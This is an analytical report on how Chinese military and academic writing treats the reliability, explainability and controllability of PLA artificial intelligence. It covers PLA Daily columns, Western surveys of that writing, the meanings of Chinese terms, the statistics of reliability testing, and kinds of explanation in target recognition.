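# Trustworthiness and explainability demands for military AI in Chinese writing

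## Who writes about military AI in China and in what words

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are building artificial intelligence into weapons, command posts and supply depots. The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Officers and scholars who write about the programme in Chinese say that the algorithms must be reliable, explainable and controllable, and that a human commander must make the final decision. How much weight to give such a statement depends on who wrote it, where it appeared and which Chinese word the English translates.

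### Intelligentization

The PLA calls the programme intelligentization (智能化, *zhinenghua*). In 2020 Xi set out the steps of military modernization as mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. In *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the American research organization RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain how the steps build on one another. Mechanization gives the PLA modern weapons in quantity. Informatization connects them and collects digital data from them. The PLA then needs AI to manage the vast amounts of data, automate some of the weapons and speed up decisions.

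According to *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*, an article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, the term "intelligentized warfare" first appeared officially in China's 2019 defence white paper, but no Chinese law or white paper defines it. The article treats as representative a definition by Li Minghai, a senior colonel and professor at the PLA's National Defence University. Li describes integrated warfare, based on an internet-of-things system, that uses intelligent weapons and matching tactics on land, at sea, in the air, in space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains.

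Guo Yuandan (郭媛丹, 2026) reported in the Global Times article *国防支出首提“智能化”* that the military's spokesman first named intelligentization among the priorities for defence spending in March 2026. A Chinese military expert whom Guo interviewed said that the work had only just begun. Wang and colleagues found that PLA publications discussed the most ambitious uses, such as faster battlefield decisions and teams of cooperating machines, only as concepts, with no concrete applications. A Chinese demand for a reliable algorithm may therefore concern a system that nobody has yet fielded.

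### What counts as an intelligent weapon

Li's definition uses another term, "intelligent weapon", and the clearest text on that term comes from an unofficial dialogue. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS) have brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. To make sure they understood each other's terms, the two teams wrote parallel glossaries, which they published in August 2024. The Chinese team issued its glossary in Chinese as Tsinghua CISS's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024) and in English as Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Four of the Chinese team's fourteen members came from PLA universities, and two of those four were retired senior colonels.

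The Chinese team defines intelligent weapons as weapons, weapon systems and associated military equipment that carry AI, sensors and automation, and so have some ability to make decisions, recognise and track targets, and attack. The entry adds that people "should retain the necessary capability to intervene" when such weapons become more autonomous. The team could cite the PLA's dictionary of military terms for older terms, such as "weapons and equipment", but it compiled this definition from the views of Chinese scholars over twenty years. The entry is therefore good evidence of how experts use the term, but weak evidence of doctrine.

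The Chinese category of "intelligent weapon" is wide. In the Pentagon definition that Brookings (2024) quotes, an autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. An intelligent weapon in the Chinese sense may do much less. A missile that uses AI to keep tracking a target that an officer has already chosen would probably qualify.

The American team's entry for "intelligent weapons" does not define a weapon. It borrows the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of intelligence in unmanned systems, which is having, and being able to exercise, "contextual autonomous capability". Engineers rate that capability by the complexity of the mission, the complexity of the environment and the machine's independence from people. The rating does not cover whether anyone ought to be able to stop the machine. The American team leaves that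 question to a separate entry on human judgement, while the Chinese team answers it within its definition. Brookings adds that none of its definitions is official.

### The newspaper, the theory journal and the universities

*PLA Daily* (Jiefangjun Bao) is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) says the newspaper usually publishes four articles on military theory every Tuesday and Thursday. Their authors range from brigade officers to university professors. *The PRC considers military AI ethics* (Metcalf, 2022) says military newspapers have "implicit authority" because the Party vets them and the PLA distributes them throughout the force.

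The pieces are short and leave little room for detail. One example is *理论纵横丨驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马*, a *PLA Daily* column of 29 July 2026 on China Military Online about keeping the fast horse of AI under rein. Wen Lihao and Yang Aihua begin it by quoting a speech in which Xi said China will ensure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Over the next five paragraphs they praise the technology, warn of its risks and call for legislation, technical safeguards and international cooperation, but they do not explain how to test whether an algorithm is reliable.

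Permission to publish a view does not make it policy. In March 2021 *PLA Daily* ran two opposed views side by side. Liang expected unmanned systems to take over nearly all combat, and Hong replied that humans must keep the "right to fire". The newspaper left readers to judge between them, and Metcalf infers that the PLA, and by extension the Party, had not decided. A claim that *PLA Daily* repeats for years deserves more weight than any single column. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) identifies one such claim, that the human commander holds final authority and responsibility.

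*China Military Science* (Zhongguo Junshi Kexue) is a leading journal of military theory, with more room for argument than a newspaper column. Articles in such journals contribute to a professional debate and do not commit the PLA to anything. Metcalf gives an example from a different military journal, in which specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Science asked in 2019 how to write rules for unmanned vehicles once an algorithm makes the choices, and who would be responsible if an intelligent weapon destroyed a civilian target by mistake. They also feared that commercial AI products would leak data about PLA personnel.

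University authors have a different standing. The National Defence University educates senior officers, and its staff write mostly on strategy and command. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is the PLA's main scientific school, and the Central Military Commission runs it directly. The army, navy, air force and logistics force have their own engineering universities, some of which publish journals. These authors know the systems at first hand but do not command anyone. Their claims tend to be narrower and easier to check than those in *PLA Daily*. For example, Wang and colleagues cite Tang Xueqin and colleagues at the logistics force's engineering university, who list the reliability of AI algorithms among the reasons AI cannot yet optimise battlefield supply.

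NUDT's teachers also shape what officers learn. The Vietnamese newspaper report *Trung Quốc dạy cách đưa AI vào kịch bản tác chiến* (Tiền Phong) describes a July 2026 article in which an NUDT group proposed rebuilding its AI course for graduate engineers around unmanned combat. Students would train simulated drones to surround a high-value target and study how biased data, changes in the environment and cyberattacks make AI fail. The group insisted that people keep the final decision.

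### What researchers have counted

Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, read every theory article that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, about 370 in all, for a study published by the US National Defense University's press. He found that 132 of them, or 36 per cent, refer to intelligentization. Military decision-making was the most common use of AI he counted, with 40 articles, followed by unmanned weapons with 27, operations to influence people's thinking with 14 and battlefield awareness with 10. This emphasis on software that advises commanders is relevant to calls in the newspaper for algorithms that commanders can understand.

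The share may be a little high for that year because authors had a new reason to take up the concept. Xi had used the word three times at the October 2022 Party congress, after no mention of the concept at the 2017 congress. Takagi also counted subjects rather than demands. He reports that many articles warn of weapons going out of control, bias in training data and unintended escalation, but he gives no figures for these warnings or for how often authors ask for reliability or explainability.

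The RAND paper covers a later period and more technical sources. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025, drawing on 16 journals in fields such as automation, command systems and missile technology. They found that this writing concentrates on the kill chain (杀伤链), the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the damage. They also found PLA authors admitting that real battlefield data are scarce, that many officers understand AI poorly, and that an enemy could plant backdoors in the software or feed it false signals.

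The two surveys seem to disagree about how much the PLA writes about escalation and AI acting beyond human control. Wang and colleagues found little writing on these dangers, but Takagi found them discussed repeatedly in *PLA Daily*. The difference in sources probably explains most of this, since an engineer writing about sensor fusion has little reason to discuss how wars start. Wang and colleagues suggest other possible explanations, including that the PLA confines such topics to classified journals. Their survey was also limited because they often had only abstracts and could not tell which articles mattered inside the PLA. Neither survey covers the theoretical debate in *China Military Science*, because the journal is not among the 16 that Wang and colleagues studied and Takagi read only *PLA Daily*.

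### Writing through foreign armies

When writing about ethics and policy, PLA authors seldom say that the PLA has a problem. According to Metcalf, a researcher worried about who would answer for an autonomous weapon's mistake usually summarises Western scholars who share that worry. This way, the researcher avoids recommending policy, which is the Party's prerogative, or revealing Chinese plans, which the PLA regards as state secrets.

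In 2021, Zhang and Yang, two NUDT scientists, published a PLA-funded study of the ethics of lethal autonomous weapons that cites only publications from outside China. They still made a recommendation, arguing that the best weapon system for now combines people and machines because it keeps the safety and stability of human judgement.

Authors who want the PLA to move faster also cite foreign armies as examples. *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* (Liu, April 2026) reported on a *PLA Daily* commentary that called the PLA's embrace of AI inevitable and pointed to the US-Israeli campaign against Iran. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) had already noted an increase in PLA commentary on American wartime AI. Earlier that year, *多国动作频频,无人作战力量强势崛起?* (裴 and 石, 2026), by Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming of the National Defence University, forecast the future of unmanned forces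 from a Swedish exercise in which one soldier controlled a hundred drones, a European swarm project and an American counter-drone system.

A passage about the Pentagon may thus express worry about the PLA, argue for catching up or simply criticize a rival. When Junzhengping Studio, an official PLA social-media account, attacked Google for loosening its limits on military AI, the aim was surely criticism. An article's ending is often the best guide to its purpose. Wu and Qiao, who listed the ethical dangers of intelligentized warfare in *PLA Daily* in 2020, closed by calling for much more research before people could control the technology and benefit from it, which is advice to Chinese readers. Discussing Chinese concerns through the United States is most common in writing on ethics and policy. The Chinese writers whom Wang and colleagues read write bluntly about their own military's data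 shortages and poorly trained officers.

The same caution may help explain why Metcalf, in 2022, found plenty of Chinese research on military AI ethics but no publicly available official PLA policy on it. Chinese diplomats had submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations arms conference in December 2021, but that paper set out the state's position for other states. There is little evidence on whether the PLA has published a policy since 2022. Wen and Yang's column of July 2026 named two recent sets of civilian rules, one on labelling AI-generated content and one on ethics review, but no military equivalent. This omission is weak evidence, because a general column could easily leave out a military policy and an internal regulation would never reach the newspaper. Outsiders may also see less than they used to, because new Chinese restrictions on military information online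 took effect on 1 March 2025, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch #1* (2025).

### The words

Most of the argument is expressed with five Chinese words. Four of them begin with 可 (*ke*), which works like the English ending "-able".

| Chinese | Romanized | English | The question it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 可信 | *kexin* | trustworthy | Does the system deserve a commander's reliance? |
| 可靠 | *kekao* | reliable | Does it perform as specified, even under enemy interference? |
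| 可解释 | *ke jieshi* | explainable | Can it show a person why it produced an output? |
| 可控 | *kekong* | controllable | Does it stay within set limits, and can people step in? |
| 信任 | *xinren* | trust | Does the commander in fact rely on it? |

A target-recognition program is reliable if it still finds tanks through smoke and jamming, explainable if it can show why it classified a vehicle as a tank, and controllable if an officer can halt it. It is trustworthy if it has enough of these qualities to justify relying on it. Trust is the officer's own attitude toward the program, and it may be mistaken.

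The American glossary similarly distinguishes a system that people can justifiably rely on from the user's decision to trust it. Brookings calls that decision a psychological process and says no method yet exists to measure it. The Chinese team drew largely on civilian standards and white papers to describe the system's own qualities. Those sources list the properties that make up trustworthiness.

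English translations blur these distinctions. The official English version of the Chinese glossary translates *kexin* as "credibly" when describing acceptable autonomous weapons, but later has an entry on "trustworthy AI". It translates *kekong* as "controllably" in one passage and "manageable" in another. Someone reading only the English could easily think these four words stood for four Chinese terms rather than two.

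"Controllable" can also mislead in the phrase 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*), "independent and controllable", which describes technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. The same word, *zizhu*, means "autonomous" in "autonomous weapon". An official who wants a *zizhu kekong* chip wants a Chinese chip, and a weapon built entirely from such parts could still be impossible to stop. "Reliable" can have a political sense in the PLA. Wang and colleagues found no PLA article devoted to "politically reliable" AI and suggest that the PLA may take political reliability for granted.

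Wen and Yang took a line from Xi that contains "reliable" and "controllable" but not "trustworthy" or "explainable", and they add neither term. The Tsinghua team quotes the passage on acceptable weapons from China's 2022 working paper for the United Nations on autonomous weapons. That passage includes *kexin* ("trustworthy") but not "explainable".

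## Reliability and the list of military requirements for algorithms

Wen and Yang called for reliable AI without explaining how anyone would recognise it. Another short *PLA Daily* article is more specific: Zeng Zilin and Zheng Zhengbing's *以工程化思维推进算法转化应用* (roughly, "using engineering thinking to get algorithms into service"), published on 11 June 2026. Zeng and Zheng list five "rigid requirements" (刚性要求) for military algorithms: high reliability, explainability, resistance to deception, strong resistance to interference, and zero tolerance of error. They also explain why algorithms disappoint in exercises and propose four remedies.

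### The five requirements

Zeng and Zheng do not define their terms. Ordinary engineering usage and the remedies they propose suggest these meanings:

| Requirement | Chinese | Meaning | How a program that finds tanks in drone video would fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reliability | 高可靠 | It performs as specified in the conditions of use | It starts missing tanks after an hour in the cold |
| Explainability | 可解释 | People can trace and check its reasoning | It labels a vehicle a tank and gives no grounds |
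| Resistance to deception | 抗欺骗 | An enemy cannot easily make it accept something false | It reports an inflatable decoy as a tank |
| Strong resistance to interference | 强抗扰 | It keeps working when the signal is jammed or degraded | It loses the tank when smoke spoils the picture |
| Zero tolerance of error | 零容错 | No mistake is acceptable | It makes any mistake at all |

Reliability covers many of the other military requirements for algorithms. Weapons are used against an enemy, so a program that mistakes a decoy for a tank is also unreliable. An article in PLA Daily (May 2020) made this point under the heading "reliability risk". It argued that reliability depends on more than design, because armies routinely break into each other's systems, and algorithms built on big data are still fragile when someone poisons the data.

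Reliability calculations can also cover both accidents and attacks. In *Reliability concepts, modeling, and prediction methods for weapon system of systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimate how many loops of observation, decision and action still work in a group of connected weapons as some parts fail at random and an enemy attacks others. In the field's usual notation, they give one class of component a failure rate of 0.00025, or one failure in 4,000 units of time, whereas Zeng and Zheng give no figures for any of their requirements.

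Zeng and Zheng prescribe training on battlefield adversarial samples (对抗样本), which are inputs that someone has altered to make a model err, to counter both deception and interference. These two problems differ more in the field than their text suggests. Smoke or jamming removes information, and an operator can often see that the picture has gone. A decoy supplies false information, which the program may report with full confidence. Their wording also blurs the distinction, because the character 扰 in their word for interference appears both in 干扰, jamming, and in 扰动, the machine-learning term for small changes to an input that fool a model.

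Civilian researchers divide the subject differently. In *人工智能韧性研究现状及展望*, a survey of AI resilience, Li Mohan, Xu Yixiao and colleagues (2026) separate robustness, defence, recovery and the capacity to evolve. The five military requirements do not include recovery, a system's ability to resume work after a failure.

The phrase 零容错 ("zero fault tolerance") is odd in an engineering article, because in computing 容错 means the ability to keep running when a part fails, and designers usually want more of it. Zeng and Zheng evidently mean that the military cannot accept errors. If so, the phrase means reliability with a failure rate of zero, which adds no new property to the list. Explainability is the only separate requirement, since a program can be right every time without being able to show why.

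### Why algorithms fail in exercises

According to Zeng and Zheng, algorithms that score very well in the laboratory often adapt badly, become less stable and resist interference poorly in real exercises. They call this 水土不服, an expression for travellers who fall ill because the water and soil of a new place don't suit them. They blame a difference in thinking between researchers, who pursue good figures under ideal conditions, and engineers, who have to make an algorithm work with other equipment, accept practical limits and keep improving it. Zeng and Zheng name no system that failed and give no scores, so their article is evidence that the complaint is considered acceptable to publish, but not of how common the failures are.

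A model learns patterns from training examples, and laboratories usually score it on more examples of the same kind. Suppose that 95 of 100 test images show tanks in clear weather and five show them in smoke. A model that gets every clear image right and every smoky one wrong will score 95 per cent, but it will be useless when the enemy lays smoke. Zeng and Zheng seem to have this problem in mind when they object to judging algorithms by static indicators alone.

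Some failures in exercises have little to do with the technology. Global Times' *PLA Army develops artillery calibration robot to improve firing accuracy on plateaus* relays a *PLA Daily* story about a regiment whose new guns fired well off target in a live-fire exercise at high altitude. The regiment traced the problem to inexperienced gunners and poor preparation for calibrating the guns. Master Sergeant Zhang Guozhu then led work on a calibration system, and the developers later fed it more than 3,000 sets of data from extreme cold, strong wind and high altitude. The system needed field data of the kind Zeng and Zheng want, but testing a better algorithm in isolation would not have revealed the gunners' inexperience or the poor preparation.

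A later *PLA Daily* article, *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms", 1 October 2026), puts more weight on that human side. It argues that a technical advantage does not automatically become combat capability. It says that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war on their own, because armies also needed suitable organization, tactics and command. This repeats Zeng and Zheng's complaint that good technology can disappoint, but it calls for a different remedy, because more rigorous testing will not help a unit that has no sound procedure for using what it tested.

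### What Chinese experts wrote from 2020 to 2022

Chinese specialists were describing most of these problems several years earlier. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) read 130 Chinese journal articles published between January 2020 and December 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16 and academics at other universities 12. The remaining 11 had other authors or gave no affiliation.

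Many of these authors doubted that current AI was trustworthy enough for war. They complained that machine learning is a black box, meaning that nobody can see how a model reaches its outputs, and that adversarial samples can deceive neural networks. Some feared that people might lose control of AI systems. Others warned that unreliable or unpredictable weapons could cause accidents, hit civilians or friendly troops, or even start a war between great powers. They also said that soldiers who distrust a system will use it badly or not at all.

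China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data to train models on. Some authors warned that data from exercises would not make up for this, because exercises lack the scale and intensity of battle. An algorithm could therefore pass the exercise that Zeng and Zheng treat as the real test and still fail in war. One group from the Dalian Naval Academy reported a more basic problem, that the navy still recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it.

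The authors agreed that testing was essential and doubted that China could yet do it well. Two pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every possible situation and that the tests themselves may be dangerous. Others complained of high costs and a lack of test standards. Several wanted developers to test each component before linking it to others, so a drone would have to pass alone and then again as part of a swarm. In the podcast interview *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024), Bresnick said his impression was that China was "in the beginning stages" of working out how to test such systems.

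The study is a good record of what specialists worried about in those years but a weaker guide to how common each worry was. Bresnick lists eight complaints about explainability and three about reliability, but only as selected examples. He found the articles by searching for AI or machine learning together with terms such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which probably brought in more writing about accidental war than a search for "logistics" would have. He also treated recommendations as signs of weakness, reasoning that authors who criticize the PLA openly may damage their careers. That is sensible, although people also recommend improvements to things that already work. He makes no claim about the authors' influence.

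One of the articles Bresnick cites most often is Zeng Zilin's 2020 study of how the US Army was adopting AI. He uses it as a source on the black-box problem, deception by adversarial samples and the importance of testing. He gives the author's name only in roman letters, so this may or may not be the Zeng who wrote the 2026 article. If they are the same person, Zeng first discussed these problems by studying the US Army and later listed requirements for the Chinese military that address them.

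Later writers describe many of the same technical problems. Zeng and Zheng still complain of idealised test conditions, weak resistance to interference and incompatible systems. Chen Yiling, Chen Qin and colleagues (2025), in *智能化武器系统中软件保障发展趋势探究*, find bottlenecks in adapting the software of intelligent weapons to the battlefield. Li and colleagues report that civilian evaluations of AI resilience also lack realistic scenarios. Worry about weaknesses an enemy could exploit also recurs in the writing that Wang and colleagues reviewed.

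Zeng and Zheng leave out bias, predictability, the shortage of combat data, and the risks of escalation and harm to civilians. They mention controllability once, as something engineers should take into account, but do not include it among the five requirements. All five "rigid requirements" for military algorithms concern performance or understanding, and none concerns harm to people. These omissions do not show that the PLA has stopped worrying about such issues, since a one-page article on engineering has little space for the causes of war.

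Technology and policy have also changed since Bresnick's sample ended. Zeng and Zheng assume that the PLA will use large models, which had barely entered military debate in 2022. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), by Bresnick and two colleagues, describes a rapid Chinese push to bring AI into the armed forces. The doubts of 2020 to 2022 evidently did not stop that push, and some of the shortcomings that prompted them may have become less serious since then.

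### Four remedies

The first remedy is common standards for data, communications and equipment interfaces, so that developers can build an algorithm once and use it anywhere. The second is to design algorithms for particular military tasks. For this, Zeng and Zheng want models that are trained against battlefield deception and whose reasoning people can trace and check. They would also have a large model in the rear analyse the whole situation, while lightweight models run on equipment at the front.

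The article names three methods for making the small models. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, quantization stores the model's numbers less precisely, and pruning removes parts that contribute little. Each method saves computing power but may change the model's behaviour in unusual cases. A front-line weapon's compressed model therefore needs its own test, even if the larger model it came from has already passed.

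Zeng and Zheng's third remedy is to check algorithms at every stage, first in simulation, then through trial use in exercises, tests against extreme opposition and checks on the actual equipment. Testers would routinely include bad weather, difficult terrain and a crowded electromagnetic environment. They would also cut communications, make equipment malfunction and use camouflage to see how the algorithm responds. This is the most useful part of the article because it defines "reliable" through conditions that a tester can create, although it doesn't specify what counts as a pass.

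The last proposed remedy is rapid updating. Units would find problems, researchers would fix them, and an exercise would test the fix before the improved version went out to the force. To speed this up, "routine" work such as adapting an algorithm to a new setting or fine-tuning its performance would need fewer approvals and follow shorter procedures.

### What zero tolerance can mean

A pass mark of zero errors is impossible to verify. Take the more modest aim of showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. A system that fails exactly that often has a 0.999 chance of passing any one trial, and a chance of 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times of passing *n* trials in a row. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence must run enough trials to push that chance below 5 per cent:

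0.999ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

They therefore need 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in all to support the same claim. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

No number of successful trials can show that a system's failure rate is zero. Even after a million clean trials, the system might fail once in every 20 million uses, since a system with that failure rate would pass a million trials about 95 per cent of the time. Short test series prove much less than they seem to. Mehr News Agency (2026), an Iranian outlet relaying an English-language report, describes a Chinese drone-swarm algorithm whose developers claim it destroys 100 per cent of targets, but does not give the number of trials. If there were 100, the true failure rate could still be almost 3 per cent.

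The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, but an enemy will try to make real use different from the trials. A program that passes 3,000 trials against ordinary camouflage may fail every time against one new pattern, and an opponent who discovers that pattern will use it again. Random trials measure ordinary breakdowns well, but testing resistance to deception also requires people who deliberately search for inputs that break the system, as Zeng and Zheng's tests against extreme opposition might do.

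"Error" needs defining too, because a program that finds tanks can either miss a real one or raise a false alarm. Its designers can reduce misses by making it report lower-confidence sightings, but this increases false alarms, which they can rule out entirely only by making it report nothing.

In published work, researchers accept errors far more readily than the slogan suggests. DonanımHaber's *Çin, Tayvan simülasyonunda yapay zeka komutanını sınadı*, a second-hand Turkish account, describes a command model from NUDT that recalled critical information with more than 90 per cent accuracy under heavy jamming in a simulated beach landing. The account presents this as a strong result, though the model might have missed almost one critical item in ten. Its developers had trained it only for coastal operations and had not tested it thoroughly in cities or mountains. They compared it with five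 experienced officers, which may be a fairer test than perfection for a program that advises a staff.

The demand can still have a practical meaning. A buyer could set a separate limit for each kind of error, very strict for firing on friendly troops and looser for a false alarm that an officer will check, and state the conditions and the confidence required. Or the PLA could make it a rule of conduct that nobody puts an algorithm into service with a known dangerous fault and that every failure in testing leads to an investigation. The second option seems closest to what Zeng and Zheng intend, because they write that developers must not carry hidden dangers onto the battlefield and must use extreme tests to find weaknesses, then repair them.

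Designers could also accept that the algorithm will sometimes be wrong and make sure that one mistake cannot do serious harm, for example by requiring confirmation from a second sensor before a weapon fires. Engineers call this fault tolerance. It probably offers more protection than demanding perfection, although a literal reading of 零容错 ("zero fault tolerance") would rule it out.

### Rapid updates and full checks

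Test results apply only to the version tested. If engineers retrain a tank-finding program on snow scenes, they change the same network that recognises tanks in forests, and it may get worse at that. Strictly, they must then restart the count of trials from zero. A unit that released a new version every month and wanted 3,000 clean trials of each would need about 100 trials a day. It might manage that in simulation but is unlikely to in live exercises, and Zeng and Zheng's sequence of checks includes both.

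The conflict is narrower than it seems because Zeng and Zheng propose to cut approvals, not tests, and they keep an exercise between the repair and its release. Slow paperwork does not make an algorithm more reliable. Their use of "routine" is a problem, however, because they count adaptation to a new setting as routine work, although they also say that algorithms fail in new settings. They do not say who decides that a change is routine or what evidence that person needs.

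Engineers elsewhere ease this conflict by rerunning a fixed set of old tests on every new version, releasing it to a few users first, and keeping the previous version ready in case the new one has problems. The modular design that Zeng and Zheng call for would help if changing one module does not affect the others. Chen Yiling and colleagues propose managing weapon software throughout its life with digital twins, which are simulated copies of the equipment. A twin would allow far more trials between releases, but it would reproduce only the conditions its builders thought to include.

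Pressure to adopt AI quickly comes from several sources. The *PLA Daily* commentary on the Iran war that Liu described, for example, urged the PLA to integrate AI faster. The author who wrote in the same newspaper in May 2020 had already warned that great powers would take risks with systems whose robustness they could not guarantee, because none of them dared to fall behind.

In July 2026 a reporter for the newspaper visited a unit's workshop at night for *“数智参谋”的算法升级了* (2026), a story about upgrading the algorithm of a "digital staff officer". The reporter found a senior engineer named Sima watching code on his screen, with mud from the exercise ground still on his kit bag. Zeng and Zheng want this kind of quick exchange between field and laboratory. Whether the exchange produces reliable software depends on what happens between Sima's last change and the next exercise. McBrien and colleagues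 recount that, in the Washington debate, Bresnick kept hearing that China would cut corners on testing to catch up, but nobody could show him an official document that said so. Zeng and Zheng ask for both harder tests and faster approvals, so their article does not settle the matter.

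## Explainability and what a military algorithm must show

For explainability, Zeng and Zheng ask developers to make an algorithm's internal decision logic clear (明晰内在决策逻辑) and its reasoning traceable and checkable (推理过程可追溯、可核查). They do not say who should trace and check the reasoning, or when. Chinese civilian documents pair "explainable" with "transparent", a word Zeng and Zheng do not use.

The demand for explainability arises from the black-box problem. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, gives two reasons why people cannot see how a system reaches its outputs. A program may have so many interlocking parts that nobody could work through them all in practice. Or it may have learned from examples, as neural networks do, in which case even its designers cannot follow what it learned. An image-recognition network typically contains millions of numbers adjusted during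 training. Engineers can read every one, but no single number stands for a feature such as "gun barrel".

### Four meanings in one sentence

The phrase "internal decision logic" suggests a model that people can read for themselves. "Traceable" (可追溯) suggests working backwards after the event, as a food company traces a bad batch to a farm. "Checkable" implies that somebody else can compare the reasoning with evidence. A developer could claim to have met the demand with any of these:

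- a readable model, simple enough for a person to follow, such as a short list of scoring rules;
- an after-the-fact explanation, which a separate method produces once the model has given its output;
- displayed reasoning, a series of steps that the software writes out on its way to a recommendation;
- a log, which records what the system received, produced and showed to people.

Suppose, for example, that a drone's recognition program labels a vehicle at the edge of a wood as a radar-guided missile launcher. The vehicle is really a decoy made of a fabric tube on a wooden frame. It has a heater in place of the engine and a small transmitter that imitates the radar.

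A readable model might give three points for a long tube, two for a warm engine and four for a radar signal nearby, and report a launcher at seven points or more. A decoy with all three features scores nine. Anyone who reads the rules can see why, and can also see that they don't check whether the vehicle has moved. The designer could subtract three points when there are no wheel tracks, which would bring the decoy down to six. The designer could also predict, without running a trial, that this change would lower a real launcher's score to six if rain had washed away its tracks.

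A weapon that follows clear rules can still attack the wrong target. Wood notes that many autonomous weapons already in service follow simple targeting rules and use little or no AI. Anti-radiation missiles, for example, seek out the radio signals of radars and jammers. An officer could explain why such a missile would head for the decoy's transmitter, but being able to explain the error would not prevent it. An enemy who obtained the rules would also know exactly what to imitate.

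The system must also detect the tube in the image before the rules can score it, and this usually takes a neural network. Some designers therefore use two stages, in which a network detects the parts and a readable rule combines the results. This confines the black box to the network, but the decoy is designed to fool the network.

The most familiar after-the-fact explanation is a heat map, which colours the areas of a picture that raised the score most. For the decoy, it would highlight the tube and the warm patch. The map could describe the model accurately and still not help the operator, because the enemy gave the decoy those features on purpose and a real launcher would produce much the same map. An explanation of what favours "launcher" over "decoy" would be more useful, but the program can provide one only if its designers trained it on decoys and gave it a label for them.

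Command software built on language models more often displays its reasoning. It might list that a vehicle has a launch tube, that a radar signal comes from the same place, and that a scout reported a missile unit nearby, then conclude that the vehicle is a launcher. An intelligence officer can check each step against its source and may notice that the scout's report is a week old. But the evidence in this example is weaker than it looks, because one decoy supplied both the tube and the signal, which seem to be independent.

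The log stores the picture, the signal, the score, the model version, what the operator's screen showed and when the operator acted, but not the reasons for the result. After a strike on the decoy, an investigator can run the same version on the same picture and change one feature at a time, which nobody has time to do in battle. The log may also reveal a cause outside the algorithm, such as a screen that showed the picture for only two seconds. An attack drone's log is lost when the drone explodes, unless the drone has already transmitted it.

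### Who needs what, and when

| Person | When | Question about the decoy | Most useful aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | During development and after a failure | Which features produce the label, and what do the rules or training data leave out? | A readable model, or heat maps from many pictures |
| Tester | Before the system enters service | Which decoys still work, and are the explanations accurate? | All four, plus people trying to fool the system |
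| Operator | Within seconds | Should I look again before passing this on? | A short warning and the main reason for doubt |
| Commander | Within minutes or hours | How much of my plan depends on this being a launcher? | Displayed reasoning, with sources and weak steps marked |
| Investigator | Days or months later | What did the system report, and what did people see? | A log and a preserved copy of the model |

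Zeng and Zheng seem to have the designer in mind. Their sentence on explainability comes in a passage about reshaping research and development "from the source", just after they recommend training against battlefield deception. It doesn't mention an officer reading an explanation during an operation.

They give testers less help. Their proposed tests include tactical camouflage, so a decoy like this one might well appear in an exercise. But they want the tests to examine an algorithm's stability and adaptability, and do not ask anyone to check whether its explanations are correct. A program could therefore pass every stage while giving its operators misleading explanations.

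They also don't specify what an investigator would need. "Traceable" reasoning seems to call for a log, but the article does not say what the log should contain or how long to keep it. These details matter more because Zeng and Zheng recommend rapid updates. If an investigator tests the decoy picture on next month's version, that version may give the right answer, and the investigator may miss the fault that caused the strike.

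### Chinese technical proposals

Zeng and Zheng name three methods for making a model smaller but none for making it explainable. They say only that developers should "vigorously develop" explainable algorithms. They also propose running distilled models at the front, but a distilled model may learn to give the same answers as the large one through a different process. An explanation of the large model's output would then be a poor guide to why the drone classified the decoy as a launcher.

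Distillation can also help explain a neural network. Engineers can train a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the network, and then read the tree. The tree is a good guide to the network only where the two agree, and they are more likely to disagree on unusual objects, such as new decoys.

Press coverage of NUDT's command model, which was tested in a simulated beach landing, focuses more on performance than explanation. According to a short Russian report by Aleksandr Ageev, *Китайский военный ИИ во время испытаний превзошел реальных командиров*, this "digital chief of staff" combines large language models with live battlefield information, filters out noise and picks out the facts that a mission's success depends on. Ageev reports that decisions were 43 per cent faster and adds, without naming a source, that battalion-level command posts are already introducing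 the system.

None of this shows whether an officer could find out why the model selected one fact and discarded another. The filtering needs explaining as much as the final recommendation does. Suppose the software discards as noise a report that the supposed launcher stayed cold all night. A complete explanation based on the remaining reports would still point to a launcher.

A useful test would show officers drone pictures that included decoys, giving one group only the program's labels and another the labels with explanations. Researchers would count missed launchers and strikes on decoys in each group, and check whether the explanations made officers more likely to accept wrong labels. Neither Zeng and Zheng nor Ageev describes such a test. The specialists whom Bresnick read were complaining about black boxes as early as 2020, so the absence of such a result from these accounts can't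 be explained by the problem being new. Newspapers are also a poor source of technical detail, and the university may have tested explanations without publicizing the results.

### Uncertainty along the chain of command

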